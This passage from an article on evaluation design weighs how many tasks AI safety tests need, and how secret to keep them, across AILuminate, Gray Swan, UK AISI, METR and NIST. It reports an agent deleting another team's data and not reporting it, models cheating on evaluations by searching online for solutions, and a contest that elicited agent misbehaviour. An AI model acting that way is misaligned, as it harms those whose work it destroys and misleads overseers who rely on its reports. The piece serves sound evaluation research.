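More prompts would not correct mistakes by the automatic judge. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and a system gives unsafe answers 0.5% of the time while its reference model does so 1% of the time. The measured rates would be about 1.5% and 2%, so the system's unsafe rate would appear to be only 25% lower than the reference model's, when it is really 50% lower.

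Having two large sets gives MLCommons a good check for overfitting. If the two sets are equally hard and a system fails on 1% of practice prompts, MLCommons would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to about 1.4% on the hidden prompts.

According to MLCommons, a cloud service sends the prompts to the tested system one at a time. A full official test therefore reveals all 12,000 hidden prompts to whoever hosts the system, which may be its developer. If each test used a random 3,000 instead, the set would last for four tests without repeats, and a test with no failures would still rule out an overall failure rate above 0.1%. But each hazard would then have only about 250 prompts, too few for a useful grade.

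### Twenty-five chances to cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps their items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary assignments, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

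GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Twenty-five scenarios are more than enough to tell those two apart, but a few scenarios can decide the order among the models with the lowest scores. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario and never on the others, and 8.0%, Gemini 4 Neon's score, if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never on the others.

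Repeating the runs makes each scenario's rate more precise but adds no new situations. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, it could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If scenarios in the same environment are so alike that only the 11 environments count as independent, that limit rises to 24%. For a company about to give an agent access to its files, this uncertainty matters more than whether the model ranks first or third.

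The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that a single attempt at an attack succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical misuse is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator worried about persistent attackers therefore needs much more precise estimates of low rates than a buyer comparing ordinary chatbots does.

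### Hunting for failures

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a failure is possible can stop at the first one. UK AISI and Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The contest had 44 target behaviours, so participants made about 1,860 attempts on average for each combination of model and behaviour.

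About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but this rate isn't an estimate of how often the agents would misbehave in ordinary use, because participants looked for weaknesses and could build on attacks that worked. The large number of attempts served to find rare weaknesses. The organisers paid $171,800 in prizes, or about 10 cents per attempt. They released the behaviours in four waves, so participants couldn't prepare for the later ones from the start.

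Leakage has a different meaning in this kind of test, because the developer is supposed to learn of successful attacks and fix the underlying weaknesses. The evaluator then needs new attacks to find out whether the developer fixed a weakness or only blocked the attack it had seen.

### The UK institute's small and large tests

UK AISI, which tests models for national security risks, can learn a lot from very few tasks when the result is one-sided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes AISI's hardest cyber range, a well-defended corporate network that models must attack. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. If the two models were equally capable and the tests independent, a split this extreme would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

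The same 12 tests can't show which of two strong models is better. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. The rule of three, used here to set a lower bound, implies that its true success rate could be as low as 76% and that of GPT-6.2 Astra as low as 78%. A government deciding how urgently to strengthen its defences may only need to know that both rates are high.

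The institute used a larger sample to study cheating during its own tests. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (2026), gives the counts for the cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

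Even at a rate of 7.8%, 37 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt, but 475 runs are far too few to rank the models reliably. Confirming the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol would take more than 8,000 runs of each model if their results were unrelated. Repeated runs of the same tasks would not be fully independent, so both estimates may be too low.

Some of the cheating consisted of searching the internet for existing solutions. An agent can therefore exploit a leaked task during the test, even if the task never entered its training data. Keeping tasks and solutions unpublished helps prevent this, as does cutting off internet access, though some tasks need it.

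### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

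Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's results on 228 tasks from about 80 families, giving less weight to each task in a large family.

The total of 228 tasks overstates how much evidence there is about a strong model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) points out that the most important tasks are those of a length that the model completes about half the time. Suppose a model's time horizon h is five hours and β is 1. The model will almost certainly pass a one-minute task, so that task provides only about one seventy-fifth as much information about h as a five-hour task.

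METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) supports this point. It reports that the task set grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and that the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of the upper end of the 95% interval to the lower end fell from 11.5 to 4.3, which made the interval 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. The square-root rule predicts a 14% reduction from the increase in total tasks, and 33% from the increase in long tasks alone. Other changes to the task set may explain some of the improvement, but most of it probably came from the added long tasks.

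METR soon needed more long tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding hundreds of short tasks would do little to solve either problem.

METR runs each task six times (typically eight in an earlier analysis), but this has a limited effect on noise because many tasks give the same result every time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With an overall pass rate near 50%, differences between runs of the same task can account for at most about a third of the variance. Running each task six times instead of once would reduce the total variance by up to 28%, equivalent to having about 38% more tasks.

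METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, partly because doing so would require many more tasks. By the rule of three, METR would need about 300 successes with no failures at a given task length to show a 99% success rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98%.

Most of the tasks are private, but METR has published statements and solutions for 34 of the 228. When METR removed those 34 tasks, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor.

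METR suspects that this drop shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate, because Claude Opus 4.6 is particularly good at tasks of this type and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Leakage of those tasks into training could also cause such a drop, and with so few long tasks it is hard to tell leakage from noise.

The task set changes irregularly. For the enlarged version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 over about ten months. The added tasks came from an existing collection and had only later passed its quality checks, so METR was not writing seven new tasks a month. For models released since 2023, the estimated time horizon doubled every 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 days on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so correcting a test can make it harder to compare results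 over time.

### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST does not need to keep its face recognition tests small to keep them secret, because it runs the companies' systems itself. In the 2006 round, as Truong and colleagues describe, NIST tested every system on the same sequestered data in the same environment, so it could compare them directly.

Such tests need to be large because some of the errors that matter are extremely rare. Suppose a border agency wants to show that a system mistakes one person for another in fewer than one in a million comparisons. By the rule of three, it would need three million independent comparisons without an error. An evaluator could get more than three million comparisons by pairing photographs of 2,500 people, but they would not be independent. Each photograph would appear in 2,499 of them, so one unusual face could cause many errors.

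NIST is extending this approach to other kinds of AI. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), introduced in July (NIST, 2026), lets outside organisations contribute private datasets and AI models for testing. Here a task is a dataset and a job to do on it. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and with results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

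Testing a model on three datasets reveals little about what it can do elsewhere, however many items each dataset contains. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. NIST plans to add more datasets, which should help, and it can keep the old ones because model developers don't receive the data.

### How access changes what leaks

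How much a developer learns depends on the terms of access as well as on k. An evaluator who uses a public interface like any other customer, without a promise from the developer to delete the data, should assume that m, the number of tasks the developer has observed, grows by k each round. But using the public interface lets the evaluator test the product customers actually use, and gives the developer less opportunity to prepare a special version.

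Some evaluators arrange access in advance. In NIST's ARIA pilot, developers gave the agency API access to the applications it tested (NIST, 2025). When METR tests a model whose weights are public, it looks for a hosting company that promises to keep no data, because most of METR's tasks are private. If the company keeps that promise, which outsiders can't easily check, m doesn't grow, and the evaluator can use more tasks without giving up secrecy.

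METR had to ask Anthropic whether Claude Opus 4.6 had been trained on METR's public tasks. An evaluator working inside the developer's company, with the right permissions, could check more directly by searching the training data and the records of who had opened the task files. This would make it easier to distinguish a leak from a lucky result, and therefore safer to reuse tasks.

Working inside the company also creates new ways for tasks to leak. The evaluator may have to store them on the company's computers, where other employees could access them. Testing several unfinished versions of a model also gives the developer more scores to learn from than a single test before release would. The agreement therefore has to cover who can read the tasks, who sees the scores and when, and what the evaluator may search. It also matters who decides what to publish, because if the company can hold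 back bad results, the published ones will be too favourable, however many tasks the evaluator used.

### What official guidance asks for

The table brings together the sizes and the reasons for them.

| Evaluation | Size | Kept secret | Renewal | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12,000 hidden prompts per language | The official prompts | New versions | Prevent overfitting |
| METR's time horizons | 228 tasks, six runs each | 194 tasks | Irregular | Measure stronger models more precisely |
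| UK AISI's hardest cyber range | 12 tests | Not known | None known | None known |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | 25 scenarios, five runs of each variant | The scenarios | None known | Keep items out of training data |
| NIST's AITE | Three datasets at launch | The datasets | More datasets in phases | Prevent contamination, within NIST's capacity |

Most of these reasons explain why the evaluator keeps tasks secret or adds more. None explains why the test has its particular size.

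The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has no single standard size either. When it searched its past evaluations for cheating, the number of samples per task differed between benchmarks, according to NIST. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, as well as national security evaluations. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase.

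A purchaser usually needs to know whether a system meets a requirement, which takes a different calculation from ranking systems. Suppose an agency requires a pass rate above 90%, and a supplier's system has a true rate of 93%. If the agency accepts a 5% risk of approving a system with a true rate of exactly 90%, it needs about 560 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming that the supplier's system meets the requirement. If the system's true rate were 98%, the agency would need far fewer. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on how close the system's true rate is to the required rate, which the agency can estimate from a small first test.

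*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released by NIST's CAISI in January 2026, is meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but can also inform procurement. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators control costs and report confidence intervals or standard errors. It also warns that giving a model internet access during a test can introduce contamination.

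NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which followed in February, describes a method related to item response theory. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods did. It needs extra assumptions about how question difficulties vary, and NIST wants evaluators to disclose them. It can also flag questions with unexpected difficulty, which may be faulty. An evaluator with a small private pool could use the method to gain precision without exposing more tasks, but would need results from enough systems to estimate the difficulties.

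The most recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to use a power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, and to reduce contamination by keeping questions or answers private. It also advises them to choose a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against the budget. That balance accounts for noise and cost but not leakage. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

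None of these bodies is known to set k by a calculation that includes noise, leakage and cost together.
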